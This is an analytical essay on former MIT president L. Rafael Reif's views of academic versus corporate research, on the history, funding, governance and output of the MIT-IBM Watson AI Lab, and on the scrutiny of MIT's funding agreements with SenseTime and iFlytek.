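# L. Rafael Reif, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and MIT's Partnerships with AI Companies

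## Reif at MIT, and his view of what universities and companies each do in research

L. Rafael Reif is a Venezuelan American electrical engineer who was president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2012 to 2022. Born in Venezuela in 1950, he earned his doctorate at Stanford, joined the MIT faculty in 1980 and worked on methods for making computer chips. He is inventor or co-inventor on thirteen patents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *L. Rafael Reif*. He headed MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, then spent seven years as provost, the university's chief academic officer, before becoming president. During his presidency, IBM committed $240 million over ten years to a joint AI laboratory, and the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek began funding research at MIT.

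Companies fund universities in several ways. A donor may specify a gift's purpose but does not buy any work or get rights to the results. In sponsored research, an outside organisation pays for university research under a contract that specifies the work and each side's rights. A joint laboratory is an ongoing research programme that a company and a university run together, with staff from both.

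Agreements are also made at different levels of the university. The president is responsible for a commitment as large as IBM's, and the World Economic Forum's *How to Survive The Fourth Industrial Revolution* lists the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab among Reif's priorities in office. A single laboratory can also find sponsors for its own researchers, as MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) did when it signed the agreement with iFlytek.

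Reif has since returned to the faculty. He is also an independent director of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures advanced AI chips, according to its annual report for 2025. In an NPR interview, *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race* (April 2026), Reif argued that the United States needs Taiwan, and TSMC in particular, to stay dominant in AI. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned that he sits on TSMC's board.

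### From basic research to the market

Reif has explained his view of research in newspaper articles, testimony to Congress and two essays for *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote nearly all of it to persuade the federal government to spend more on universities, so he gives his views on company research mostly in passing.

Reif's argument in *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026) starts from the claim that the "best innovation generally occurs where the best science occurs." He uses "the best science" to mean basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. He draws on the historian Joel Mokyr, who traced the sustained growth of the Industrial Revolution to a scientific culture that had spread knowledge of why things work. People who know why a process works can improve it more easily, and each improvement helps with the next.

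In *America's Coming Brain Drain* (2025), Reif listed technologies that came out of American university laboratories, including the internet, CRISPR gene editing and the artificial neural networks behind generative AI. He also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that government support for non-defence research and development accounts for at least a fifth of productivity growth in American business since the Second World War. This estimate is better evidence for public funding than for universities, because government laboratories and contractors spend part of the money. The claim also holds more clearly for invention than for industry. Reif points out that Americans invented and developed lithium iron phosphate batteries, solar panels and the laser sensors in self-driving cars, and that China now has near monopolies on all of them.

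Reif takes one of his reasons for having universities do basic research from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American science during the Second World War and whose report *Science: The Endless Frontier* shaped federal funding after it. Bush thought universities were under less pressure than industrial laboratories to produce quick, tangible results. Reif himself says most industry research is "inevitably" narrower and closer to a commercial benefit. He explained the difference most plainly in the *Higher Education Webinar* (2025) held by the Council on Foreign Relations, on whose board he sits. A company, he said, has a road map of products and does research so that a product will be ready in five or ten years, while universities create "not just new road maps, but new roads". Ten years is a long time in computing, so he seems to be less concerned with speed than with who chooses the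 research question and for what purpose.

His other reason is students. He told The Boston Globe, in *MIT’s Ex-President Says Universities Need a Better message* (2026), that companies and national laboratories do not have them, and that people learn to do research only by doing it. In *Trump’s cuts threaten US lead in science and technology* (2025), Reif also argued that staying ahead in AI means finding more conventions to challenge, which is what students and young faculty do. His example was DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose chatbot undercut the belief that advanced AI needs enormous numbers of high-end chips. But DeepSeek is a company spun out of a hedge fund, as Reif noted three months later, so the example supports unconventional research without doing much to show that universities are essential to it.

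In his *Written Testimony* (2020) to the House Committee on Ways and Means, Reif proposed work on AI algorithms that learn from far less data. He argued that China's larger population and looser legal limits gave it an advantage in data, and that such algorithms would eliminate that advantage. He distinguished this work from perfecting existing algorithms and called it the kind of research "most likely to be done at universities".

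"Most likely" leaves room for exceptions such as Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. In *Strong universities make for a strong United States* (2024), Reif described how Bell Labs set out in the 1940s to replace bulky vacuum tubes and invented the transistor, which won a Nobel Prize. He calls this use-inspired basic research, meaning work at the frontier of science but aimed at a specific technical problem. He wrote that the heyday of Bell Labs is long over, but that universities can take on its role. The premise therefore describes what most companies choose to do now, and a company with enough money and time could be an exception again.

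### Who pays, and where discoveries stall

If companies mostly fund research they expect to use, someone else has to fund the rest, and Reif believes that is the federal government's role. According to his 2025 essay, the federal share of academic research funding fell from 61 percent in 2012 to 55 percent in 2021, while the share that universities paid themselves rose from 21 to 25 percent. Universities therefore made up most of the difference, and the share from all other sources combined, including companies, states and foundations, rose from about 18 to 20 percent.

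Reif acknowledges that federal research spending has grown in real terms, though its share of the federal budget has fallen from over a tenth in the mid-1960s to 3 percent. Federal money for academic research came to nearly $60 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, and he worries that no endowment can cover that amount. He told The Boston Globe that companies can't cover it either. They fund universities "quite a bit", but they pay for research that fits their road map, which is "not quite exploratory". He does want their help in an emergency, and in the 2025 webinar he proposed that industry, foundations, venture capital and state governments join universities in a fund to keep laboratories open for one to three years.

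ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, also wants more federal research money and shares Reif's alarm about China, but in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 5* it calls for research that gives "tangible mid-term benefits" to firms in strategic industries. That would move public money towards work that Reif expects companies to pay for. Reif went some way in the same direction in *Is the 'endless frontier' at an end?* (2020), where he backed a bill to authorise $100 billion over five years for research and related activities, with a new directorate at the National Science Foundation to focus on ten technologies, including AI. He insisted, though, that the directorate should fund fundamental research and that curiosity-driven work should continue beside it.

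Finally, Reif thinks that many American inventions stall or move abroad after the discovery because they lack patient capital, meaning investment that can wait many years for a return. Venture investors like software because it needs little money and pays back quickly. By his figures, software startups receive 39 percent of American venture dollars and energy startups receive 2 percent. A company that makes a new physical product may have to invent its own manufacturing process and build a supply chain from nothing, which can take years and billions of dollars before a pilot plant opens.

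One of his examples is A123, a battery company that came out of an MIT laboratory in 2001, went bankrupt in 2012 and was bought by a Chinese car-parts firm. By his own account, the American market for electric cars was too small for A123 to make a profit. More patient investors might have kept it in business, but its immediate problem was a lack of customers.

MIT responded in 2016 by creating The Engine, which combined an investment fund with laboratory space, specialised equipment and a network of experts. It was meant to support young companies until ordinary venture capital would fund them. Its best-known company is Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which makes superconducting magnets for fusion power. Commonwealth has since raised $3 billion, and Google has agreed to buy half the output of its first power plant on the grid. The company has succeeded in raising money and finding a customer,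 but the plant is not yet running and the technology is still unproven at scale.

In April 2026 Reif proposed doing the same nationally through a government corporation, an independent federal body that Congress would create and that could earn revenue. His model is the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exporters when private lenders will not. The corporation would offer startups investments, loans and loan guarantees at the riskiest stages, such as building a first factory. It could also arrange for the government to commit in advance to buying a product, which would address the problem that caused A123 to fail.

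In the same essay, Reif attacks the Trump administration for taking an equity stake in Intel, arguing that state ownership makes a company's success depend on its connections and makes the government both regulator and owner. A corporation that invests in startups runs some of the same risk. Reif's safeguard is a board of business leaders, investors and academics with fixed terms that do not follow the political calendar. He has reason to care about that because Sublime Systems, a cement company that came out of The Engine, won an $87 million federal grant under one administration in 2024 and lost it under the next in 2025. But Congress would write the corporation's mission and could rewrite it, so fixed terms would slow political interference but not end it.

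### What changed after 2018

Much of this was already in an article Reif published in *The New York Times* in August 2018, while he was president of MIT. According to MIT News' *President Reif urges “farsighted national strategy” to address China competition*, the article's main point was that stopping Chinese theft of intellectual property would not be enough to keep the United States ahead, and that the best response was federally funded research at universities. Nelson (2018), in *MIT president urges U.S. to not merely react to China*, listed its recommendations: steady multiyear funding for AI, partnerships between universities and government on early-stage research, and policies to train talent at home and welcome it from abroad. The article also called universities, with their "long-term federal support", one of America's great assets, in a passage quoted in the Association of American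 Universities' *China’s Challenge Is America’s Opportunity*.

Patient capital does not appear in those summaries, though Reif had proposed something like The Engine well before them, in 2015. By his 2020 testimony, patient capital was one of his main themes, and he suggested that Congress use tax policy to encourage it. For several years he asked for more organisations like The Engine, with federal help to start them. He did not propose a single national corporation until 2026.

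The bigger change was that he put more of the blame on Washington. In 2018 he feared it would concentrate on defence against China and neglect American research, but by 2025 he feared it would wreck that research by cancelling grants, cutting agency budgets and driving foreign students away. He had warned in 2018 that, unless America responded urgently, China would probably become the most advanced technological nation "in not much more than a decade". The 2026 essay presents this as well under way, citing an Australian Strategic Policy Institute finding that China led in high-quality research in 66 of 74 strategically significant technologies. The finding covers research rather than products, but Reif had thought America's lead was safest in research.

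### Basic research inside AI companies

Reif's premise about companies is harder to defend in AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in 2017. In 2026, AI companies began to produce major results in pure mathematics.

In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly the same distance apart. OpenAI explained that points in a line give slightly fewer pairs than there are points, a square grid gives about twice as many pairs as points, and in the best construction then known, the number of pairs grew only a little faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that do much better, which mathematicians had believed for decades was impossible.

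In September OpenAI said that another of its models had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, a point at which the solution breaks down. This is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a well-known list of hard problems in mathematics. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, which described the problem as having "no clear practical value". This is very hard to reconcile with the view that company research is narrow work on the next product.

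One reply is that such results rest on earlier academic work. In 2016, for example, the quantum computing theorist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games in which two players share quantum entanglement. He showed that if they play many rounds at once, their chance of winning every round falls at least at a certain polynomial rate. OpenAI later settled an open question by proving that the chance falls exponentially, which is much faster. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes the proof as starting where his own paper left off and then going beyond it.

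People made the same point more angrily after the Navier–Stokes proof. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, while working on the problem with a collaborator. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI denies having seen the work early. The episode shows university mathematicians relying on a company's tools for their own basic research, so universities and companies now depend on each other.

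I would not put much weight on the reply about earlier work.

Academic mathematics also builds on earlier academic mathematics, and it is still regarded as basic research. The reply does show that companies would have had less to build on without universities. That supports Reif's case for funding universities, but not his contrast between the two kinds of research.

Other parts of Reif's argument are stronger. Proving a famous theorem is good publicity for a model, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to fund the Navier–Stokes proof, and it could spend the money elsewhere once such proofs stop impressing customers. Bell Labs shows that a company's basic research can decline. OpenAI also had not released the model when it announced the result, so outsiders could read the theorem but could not use the model that proved it. None of these results has to do with training students.

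### MIT's own history with company money

Reif's 2025 essay comes closest to discussing company partnerships in its short history of MIT. MIT opened to students in 1865 as a polytechnic focused on applied science and engineering. Early in the twentieth century it became strong in applied research, often in partnership with companies such as AT&T and General Electric. The federal government did not yet fund university research, and Reif calls industry support a matter of financial survival. He also says the work had the lasting benefit of making MIT unusually good at moving inventions into the marketplace.

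By the 1920s, however, MIT's leaders and alumni had begun to worry that a commercial focus was limiting the university. In 1930 they recruited the physicist Karl Compton as president. Three years earlier, Compton had argued that universities should pursue pure science as well as industrial work, because only at universities could people do pure science without commercial pressure. He wanted to fund it by taxing enterprises that profited from science. Large federal funding arrived only with World War II, and it was for a specific purpose. MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed more than 100 radar systems in five years. Reif cites the laboratory as a model of use-inspired research, so he does not object to funders having a goal.

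Reif's successor as president, Sally Kornbluth, divides the work in much the same way. In MIT's *America built world's greatest research engine. Now it's shrinking*, she challenged the claim that industry can make up the shortfall, and described what MIT has done with industry since its founding as "applied technical research".

Neither of Reif's *Foreign Affairs* essays mentions the IBM laboratory, so his view of a company-funded AI laboratory has to be inferred. His remarks to The Boston Globe suggest that he would expect such a laboratory to stay fairly close to its sponsor's road map. The history suggests that he would still value it as a way of getting ideas into use, provided that company money did not come to set the direction of the whole university. The danger of companies setting that direction was much smaller in 2021 than in 1925, because federal money made up 55 percent of academic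 research funding nationally, but it grows if federal support shrinks and companies are among the few remaining funders.

IBM's ten-year commitment is at the long end of the time Reif says companies will wait for a product, and much longer than most venture investors will wait. If university researchers have real influence over the choice of projects, the lab could study questions that no company would include in a product road map.

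## How the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab was set up, what it produced and what replaced it

On 7 September 2017 IBM and MIT announced that IBM planned to invest $240 million over ten years in a joint laboratory, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Anantha Chandrakasan, then MIT's dean of engineering, negotiated for the university. He told Axios that the talks had begun only that summer.

By 2017, IBM needed to repair its reputation in AI. Its Deep Blue computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 and its Watson system had later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were now leading the field. According to MIT Technology Review's *IBM and MIT Bet That Materials and Quantum Advances Will Supercharge AI* (2017), critics had also accused IBM of overhyping the AI services it sold under the Watson name. MIT, a leader in AI in the 1950s, had also lost ground to those four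 companies.

Reif's recorded role was small. He attended the signing ceremony and contributed a statement to the announcement, which MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences republished. He said breakthroughs often come from "fresh thinking inspired by new kinds of research teams". The statement was general enough to apply to almost any partnership, and he did not discuss who would choose the projects, who would own the results or how a company's research differs from a university's.

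In MIT News' *3Q*, Chandrakasan said that the laboratory would work on both basic research and applications, and that he hoped to use it as a template for other dealings with industry. MIT made a smaller agreement in 2019, when the insurer Liberty Mutual committed $25 million over five years to AI research.

### Who ran it and how they chose projects

Chandrakasan co-chaired the laboratory with Dario Gil, then IBM's vice president for AI research. David Cox, who took leave from Harvard, where he worked on neuroscience and AI, directed IBM's side. Antonio Torralba directed MIT's side in 2019, and Aude Oliva had taken over by 2021. The researchers worked on the MIT campus and at IBM's research laboratory in Kendall Square, the business district next to campus.

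The 2017 plan had four research areas:

- **Algorithms:** systems that can handle more than one specialised task, and that can learn from limited data as well as from large amounts.
- **Physics of AI:** new materials and devices for AI hardware, and the overlap between quantum computing and machine learning.
- **Applications to industries:** mainly health care and cybersecurity. IBM had the headquarters of its businesses in both fields at the Kendall Square site.
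- **Shared prosperity:** the economic effects of AI, and ways to spread its benefits more widely.

IBM and MIT also said the laboratory's scientists would publish their work and contribute to open-source releases. A "distinct objective" of the laboratory was to encourage MIT faculty and students to found companies based on its inventions.

Reif told Congress in 2020 that universities were the most likely place for research on learning from limited data. By then, IBM had been funding a laboratory at MIT whose goals included such research for over two years. Reif could still be right about where the research happens, but in this case a company had agreed to pay for it.

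Researchers from both sides proposed projects together. In Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, Cox said the ideas "bubble up" from the two organisations, though the leaders sometimes suggested changes to a project's focus or scope. According to MIT's reports to the president (MIT, 2021), experts from MIT and IBM reviewed each proposal, a steering committee with two members from each side discussed them, and the chairs made the final awards after a ranking, so both organisations had a say at every stage. MIT (2019) counted 253 proposals and 83 grants in the first two years, so about one proposal in three succeeded.

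Chandrakasan said the researchers did not have to use IBM's products and could pick whatever technology suited their work, according to *IBM Ponies Up $240 Million For Watson Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT* (Darrow, 2017). The article also reported that no single company had funded an entire MIT laboratory before.

### Who owns the results, and what other companies could buy

IBM and MIT do not appear to have published their agreement, so its terms on intellectual property are known only from press reports. According to CIOL's *IBM and MIT team up for a new joint AI lab*, IBM and MIT would jointly own what the lab produced, and IBM would have an option to use it in commercial products. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Names, Big Funding* attributed the same terms to the news site VentureBeat and said the matter was not completely clear.

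MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research* sets out MIT's usual terms, which are less generous to sponsors. When MIT researchers alone make an invention, the sponsor can seek an exclusive or non-exclusive licence. MIT cannot fix the royalty in the research contract, because American tax rules require a fair market price at the time the patent becomes available. If the press reports are accurate, IBM got more than an ordinary sponsor would, at least for inventions that its own staff had no part in. But the reports may have been loosely describing joint inventions.

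From 2019, other companies could join the lab as members. The first four were Samsung, the medical device maker Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv. Cox told Xconomy (*New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*) that members' money might eventually double the original $240 million, but he declined to say how much they were paying. By 2021 the lab had seven members, which had added $30 million, an eighth of the amount needed to double the original funding.

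Each member had between one and five research projects under way at a time. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022) also describes other benefits of membership: licences to selected intellectual property, help recruiting MIT students and the chance to "drive project direction" around members' own data and uses.

In one such project, a company wanted to automate visual inspection in its factories. Traditional methods would have required hundreds of new models, one for each product line, and training them would have cost more than the automation saved. The laboratory's researchers developed a way to apply a model from one product line to another. Their prototype needed 70 percent less training data and took 16 months to reach a pilot on the production line.

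For another member, they ranked 175 marketing measures by how well each was expected to keep customers from leaving. The laboratory reported this work as a success but gave no figures on customer retention, so it is much weaker evidence of a benefit than the factory pilot.

### Where the money went

According to the announcement, IBM's $240 million would support research by IBM scientists as well as MIT scientists, so Axios was wrong to report that IBM had "donated" the money to MIT. IBM did donate a supercomputer worth nearly $12 million to MIT around the same time.

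Neither MIT nor IBM seems to have published how the $240 million is divided between them. The best clue is the laboratory's spending in the 2020–21 academic year, which MIT put at $9.4 million. Of this, $8.1 million was for research administered by MIT's departments, laboratories and centres, which suggests that the total covers only MIT's side. If so, MIT's side spent about 40 percent of the $24 million a year needed to spend $240 million evenly over ten years. If the total covers the whole laboratory, IBM was far behind that pace in 2020–21.

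By April 2026 the laboratory had funded more than 210 projects and more than 500 students and postdocs. The projects involved over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers and led to more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles. If IBM spent at a constant rate, it would have spent about $207 million by then, or just under $1 million per project and about $138,000 per article.

This is only a rough estimate, because actual spending is unknown and the sum includes IBM's own research. If MIT's side had instead spent $9.4 million every year, it would have spent about $81 million by April 2026, or a little under $390,000 per project. Both estimates are plausible for projects that often ran for several years. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which replaced the Watson AI Lab, expects to pay $150,000 to $300,000 per project per year, according to its *Call for Proposals* (2026).

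The cost per article is the less reliable of the two figures because the laboratory has counted papers in different ways. In 2019 MIT reported more than 50 papers written by MIT and IBM researchers together, while Cox gave a total of 110 that September. By 2021 the count of joint papers had reached just over 130, including 30 from the latest year. The 1,500 articles therefore probably include many with authors from only MIT or only IBM.

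The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, a summary of 2017 to 2026, also reports 61 patent disclosures and 54 innovations that member companies put to use. A disclosure is an inventor's report of a possible invention, not a granted patent. Neither the summary nor the April 2026 announcement gives the number of companies founded, although founding companies was one of the original aims.

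### What the researchers found

Some of the laboratory's most useful work made language models cheaper to run. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, typically take up 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, but 4 bits allow only 16 different values. If a few numbers are much larger than the rest, those 16 values have to cover a wide range, and most of the others get rounded to the same few values.

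MIT's Song Han, Chuang Gan and their colleagues developed two methods for this problem. SmoothQuant evens out the extreme values so that a model can run on 8-bit numbers, and AWQ compresses the weights to 4 bits. In one case the methods cut memory use to a quarter and tripled the speed while preserving performance, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025). Going from 16 bits to 4 should save that much memory, but it is harder to do so without making the answers worse.

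The same group's StreamingLLM is designed for long conversations. A chatbot normally keeps a growing record in memory of everything said so far. StreamingLLM keeps only the first few tokens (short pieces of text) and the most recent ones, so memory use stays fixed, but the model can no longer use the middle of the conversation.

Other projects were much further from a product. Jesús del Alamo, Ju Li and Bilge Yildiz of MIT worked with IBM researchers on a tiny resistor that imitates a synapse, the connection between two brain cells. Voltage pulses push protons from a palladium reservoir through a layer of glass into a tungsten oxide channel, changing its resistance. The device keeps that resistance afterwards, so it can store a number and calculate with it in the same place. It worked 10,000 times faster than biological synapses, but these are slow by electronic standards, so the result does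 not mean that the device is faster than ordinary chips. In 2022 the team still had to scale it up to large arrays.

Irene Ko, who finished a doctorate at MIT in 2024 and now works at IBM, told Hinkel (2026), in *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, that the laboratory had also funded her research on trustworthy AI. Ko studied how far someone can alter an input, such as a picture, before a classifier might change its answer. One way to guarantee that alterations below a certain size will not change the answer is randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Ko found that this can make the classifier significantly less fair between classes, the categories into which it sorts inputs. A classifier can therefore become more robust overall while remaining much less robust for some kinds of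 input than for others.

### The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab

In April 2026, about seventeen months before the original ten years ended, MIT and IBM replaced the laboratory with the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, which covers AI, algorithms and quantum computing. The first laboratory had some quantum projects, but Cox says they were mostly theoretical. He expects quantum computers to solve certain important problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long, though not to be faster at most everyday tasks. IBM also has a commercial interest in quantum computing, as it plans to deliver the first fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2029.

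Cox and Oliva remain as directors, and Chandrakasan, now MIT's provost, remains as MIT's chair. IBM's chair is Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research. Each area has a lead from each side:

| Area | MIT lead | IBM lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jacob Andreas | Kenney Ng |
| Algorithms | Vinod Vaikuntanathan | Vasileios Kalantzis |
| Quantum | Aram Harrow | Hanhee Paik |

Shared prosperity is no longer a separate research area. The plans for AI do include transparency and trust, but as requirements for the systems that businesses use. Research on how AI affects jobs or incomes could still get funding, though it doesn't clearly fit into the new structure.

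In the joint announcement, Chandrakasan spoke of "our work together over the next 10 years". MIT and IBM announced no sum and did not say whether IBM had spent the whole $240 million or would carry any of it over.

### Does company money steer the research?

In 2017, when the lab had just opened, Inside Philanthropy asked how much the profit motive affects what researchers develop in arrangements like this one. Nobody could answer that for the lab yet, but some evidence has appeared since.

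By 2024 a significant part of the laboratory's research had gone into improving Granite, IBM's family of language models, and watsonx, its AI platform for businesses. One team worked on running models efficiently on IBM's NorthPole chip. Others used new compression methods to make it cheaper for a Granite model to translate Cobol, an old programming language that banks still use, into Java. These projects served IBM's interests, and MIT researchers probably would not have chosen all of them without IBM.

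The general move towards language models is weaker evidence, because most of the field made it too. Ji Lin, one of Han's doctoral students, began by shrinking vision models to fit on tiny devices. He then found that memory was also the bottleneck for large language models, and that much of the earlier work carried over. He would have had good scientific reasons to change direction whoever funded the work.

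Cox does not deny IBM's influence. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he said that the laboratory's early work was more speculative and that generative AI had changed what it studies, although it still makes "exploratory and contrarian bets". He also described an MIT professor who likes working with IBM because the company pushes him towards interesting problems. Cox argues that practical problems often lead to general insights, which is close to what Reif calls use-inspired basic research.

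That is a reasonable defence of some steering, but it would be more convincing from someone other than IBM's director, and the professor he quotes chose to take part. Researchers whose proposals were rejected, or who never applied because their questions were of no use to IBM, might disagree. A fair test would compare the rejected proposals with the successful ones, or the same researchers' topics before and after IBM funded them.

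Cox also said that industry was increasingly dominating AI even when he was a professor, because the research required so many resources, and that the problem has become far worse since. Some MIT researchers may therefore have to choose between doing research that needs those resources with a company and not doing it at all. In that case, IBM's influence is a drawback of the arrangement, but losing IBM would not necessarily give them more freedom.

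In at least one project, researchers have kept working on the same scientific question, which is how machines can connect what they see and hear with language. Jim Glass of MIT, who works on the project with IBM researchers, told Hinkel (2026), in *Q&A*, that it had been going for many years with roughly the same team. They began with models that learned to match spoken captions to pictures without any text, and later moved on to other sounds and to video. They have also released public tests that anyone, including IBM's competitors, can use to measure a model.

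The laboratory is too small to set the direction of MIT as a whole. According to MIT, companies sponsored $176 million of research there in the 2025 fiscal year, about a fifth of the total, with the money coming from more than 400 organisations. The laboratory's $9.4 million in 2020–21 equals about 5 percent of that $176 million. Its influence within AI is probably much greater, since over 150 faculty members have taken part.

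The new laboratory may give researchers less room for long-term work than its ten-year horizon suggests. The old one offered both single-year and multi-year grants, and in 2020–21 it started two large projects as long-term bets. The first call for proposals in 2026 offered one year of funding and asked for milestones and deliverables. Researchers can apply again, but a professor who wants to spend five years on a question with no clear use to IBM would have to keep persuading reviewers from MIT and IBM to fund it.

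## The iFlytek and SenseTime agreements and the scrutiny they drew

When SenseTime and iFlytek began funding MIT in 2018, critics worried less that the money would steer MIT's research, the main concern about IBM's funding, than about what the two companies were doing in China. Journalists and human rights groups linked both to the police in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *Banned, But Not Broken* (Hawkins, 2020) cites American estimates that the authorities there have detained between 800,000 and 2 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other minorities in camps that China calls vocational training centres.

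### SenseTime and the Intelligence Quest

SenseTime makes computer vision software, including face recognition. In February 2018 it became the first company to join the MIT Intelligence Quest, a new university-wide programme to study human and machine intelligence together and apply the results in other fields. *MIT and SenseTime announce effort to advance artificial intelligence research*, published by MIT News, described the arrangement as an "alliance" that would cover computer vision, medical imaging, robotics and algorithms inspired by human intelligence.

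SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, earned his doctorate at MIT in 1996, using computer vision to classify underwater images. Eric Grimson, one of his advisers, was by then MIT's chancellor for academic advancement and welcomed the alliance as a way to deepen the relationship.

In August 2018 the alliance announced its first 27 projects, slightly fewer than the 30 to 50 that Synced's *MIT and SenseTime Become Allies in AI* (2018) had suggested. Each would last a year, and together they involved about 50 senior researchers. Most had little to do with face recognition. According to MIT News' *MIT-SenseTime Alliance funds projects from all five schools*, one team wanted to turn ideas from linguistics into learning algorithms, and other researchers worked on vaccines for skin cancer and fairer agricultural markets. A few projects were closer to SenseTime's business, such as one on a low-power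 way for small devices to analyse images.

MIT never announced how much SenseTime had promised, but Hawkins's reporting allows an estimate. MIT said that SenseTime gave money three times in 2018, through the MIT Hong Kong Foundation, and once in 2019. MIT's disclosures to the government list three donations from that foundation in 2018, totaling $8.5 million, and an unnamed source put the 2019 gift at $1 million to $4 million. If the disclosures refer to the same three donations, SenseTime had given $9.5 million to $12.5 million. MIT also said that the four gifts made up more than half of the pledge, which would put the whole pledge below $25 million, at most about a tenth of IBM's commitment.

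Legally, the money was a gift, not sponsored research. Richard Lester, MIT's associate provost, told Hawkins that MIT faculty had devised and selected the projects, that the results would be publishable and that any intellectual property "belongs solely to MIT". On those terms, SenseTime had much less influence over the research than IBM, whose staff helped to review proposals and choose projects. Even with full control of the research, MIT could still face the objection that it should not have taken the money.

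Reif does not seem to have commented publicly on SenseTime. MIT quoted several of its officials in the two announcements, but not him. His closest recorded connection with either company is the MIT China Summit in Beijing in November 2018, where he gave welcoming remarks. MIT's programme (2018) lists SenseTime and iFlytek among the sponsors, and Tang spoke in the same session as iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, and the director of CSAIL, Daniela Rus. According to MIT, Reif and members of its governing board met China's vice president, Wang Qishan, the day before the summit to discuss US-China relations and scientific collaboration.

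Reif told Xing (2018), in *Sharing a technological vision*, that MIT was holding the summit because it had long-standing ties with China and needed to work with talented people there on problems such as climate change and food security. He added that more of MIT's faculty and students came from China than from any other foreign country. These are good reasons to work with Chinese scientists, but they do not help much in deciding which Chinese companies MIT should take money from.

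### iFlytek's agreement with CSAIL

The iFlytek agreement was a separate arrangement, made by one laboratory. iFlytek is a speech recognition company based in Anhui province in eastern China. In June 2018 Rus and Liu signed a five-year research agreement, which MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek* said would involve three professors:

- **Randall Davis** would work on human-computer interaction, including interfaces for health care.
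- **Jim Glass**, who also worked with IBM, would study unsupervised speech processing, in which a system learns from recordings without being given transcripts.
- **Joshua Tenenbaum** would try to build more human-like AI, using findings about how children's minds develop and how the brain works.

CSAIL and iFlytek did not disclose the sum. MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL launches five-year research partnership with iFlyTek* said that the company's researchers would work with CSAIL's, which suggests a closer relationship than SenseTime's gift. It may not have been very close in practice, since Davis said a year later that iFlytek had sent nobody to work in his laboratory. He also said that the company had not interfered with his research, which used AI to help diagnose cognitive decline. Glass said that it had not interfered either.

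CSAIL did not say in its announcement who chose the three projects. Davis said that iFlytek had no exclusive access to his results, but that leaves open whether the company received data or code from any of the projects, or saw results before publication. Lester was much more specific about SenseTime.

Glass's research was the closest to iFlytek's business. Methods that learn without transcripts are particularly useful for languages with few transcribed recordings, and iFlytek said it could develop systems for Uyghur and Tibetan. The company might have used the research for such systems, but this is not evidence that it did.

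### The evidence about iFlytek

CSAIL signed the agreement eight months after Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that iFlytek was helping Chinese police build a national database of voice patterns. A voice pattern, or voiceprint, records the features that distinguish one person's voice, so that software can recognise that person in other recordings. Human Rights Watch relied on official tenders, police reports and iFlytek's website, and found that iFlytek was the designated supplier of the voice-pattern collection systems that police in Xinjiang and Anhui had bought.

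iFlytek had also set up a trial system in Anhui with a telephone company. It listened for particular voices in live phone calls and alerted the police when it recognised one. The technology had limits at the time. A speech recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that such a system could search at most 50 phone lines at once for a single voice, and Anhui's police had collected only 70,000 voice patterns by 2015. Human Rights Watch had written to iFlytek that August to ask about its work for the police and its human rights policies, and got no answer.

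In *Risky partner*, a longer Reuters investigation published in June 2019, Harney (2019) found a 2016 notice that named an iFlytek subsidiary as the only supplier of 25 voiceprint systems to police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang. Reuters could not confirm that iFlytek had delivered them. Another subsidiary had signed an agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration in 2017 to work on interpreting speech and translating judicial documents.

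Reuters found 31 other documents naming the first subsidiary, under its current or an earlier name, as a supplier of voiceprint products or services to 25 police departments and China's Ministry of Public Security. Eight of the departments and the ministry confirmed using the technology. Most of the documents came from Anhui, so the evidence that iFlytek sold voiceprint systems to the police is stronger than the evidence about what it did in Xinjiang.

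iFlytek declined to discuss its business with security agencies. It told Reuters that "some of the cooperation and content relates to security matters", that it was a socially responsible company and that its research with MIT was about using AI "to build a beautiful world". It did not deny the sales.

The Reuters investigation found no evidence that MIT or the other universities iFlytek funded had directly helped to create technology for the company, or that their work was meant for use in Xinjiang. The campaign group Save Uighur accused MIT of helping iFlytek, SenseTime and the telecommunications company Huawei develop technologies that China used against its own people, an accusation that Reuters' findings do not support.

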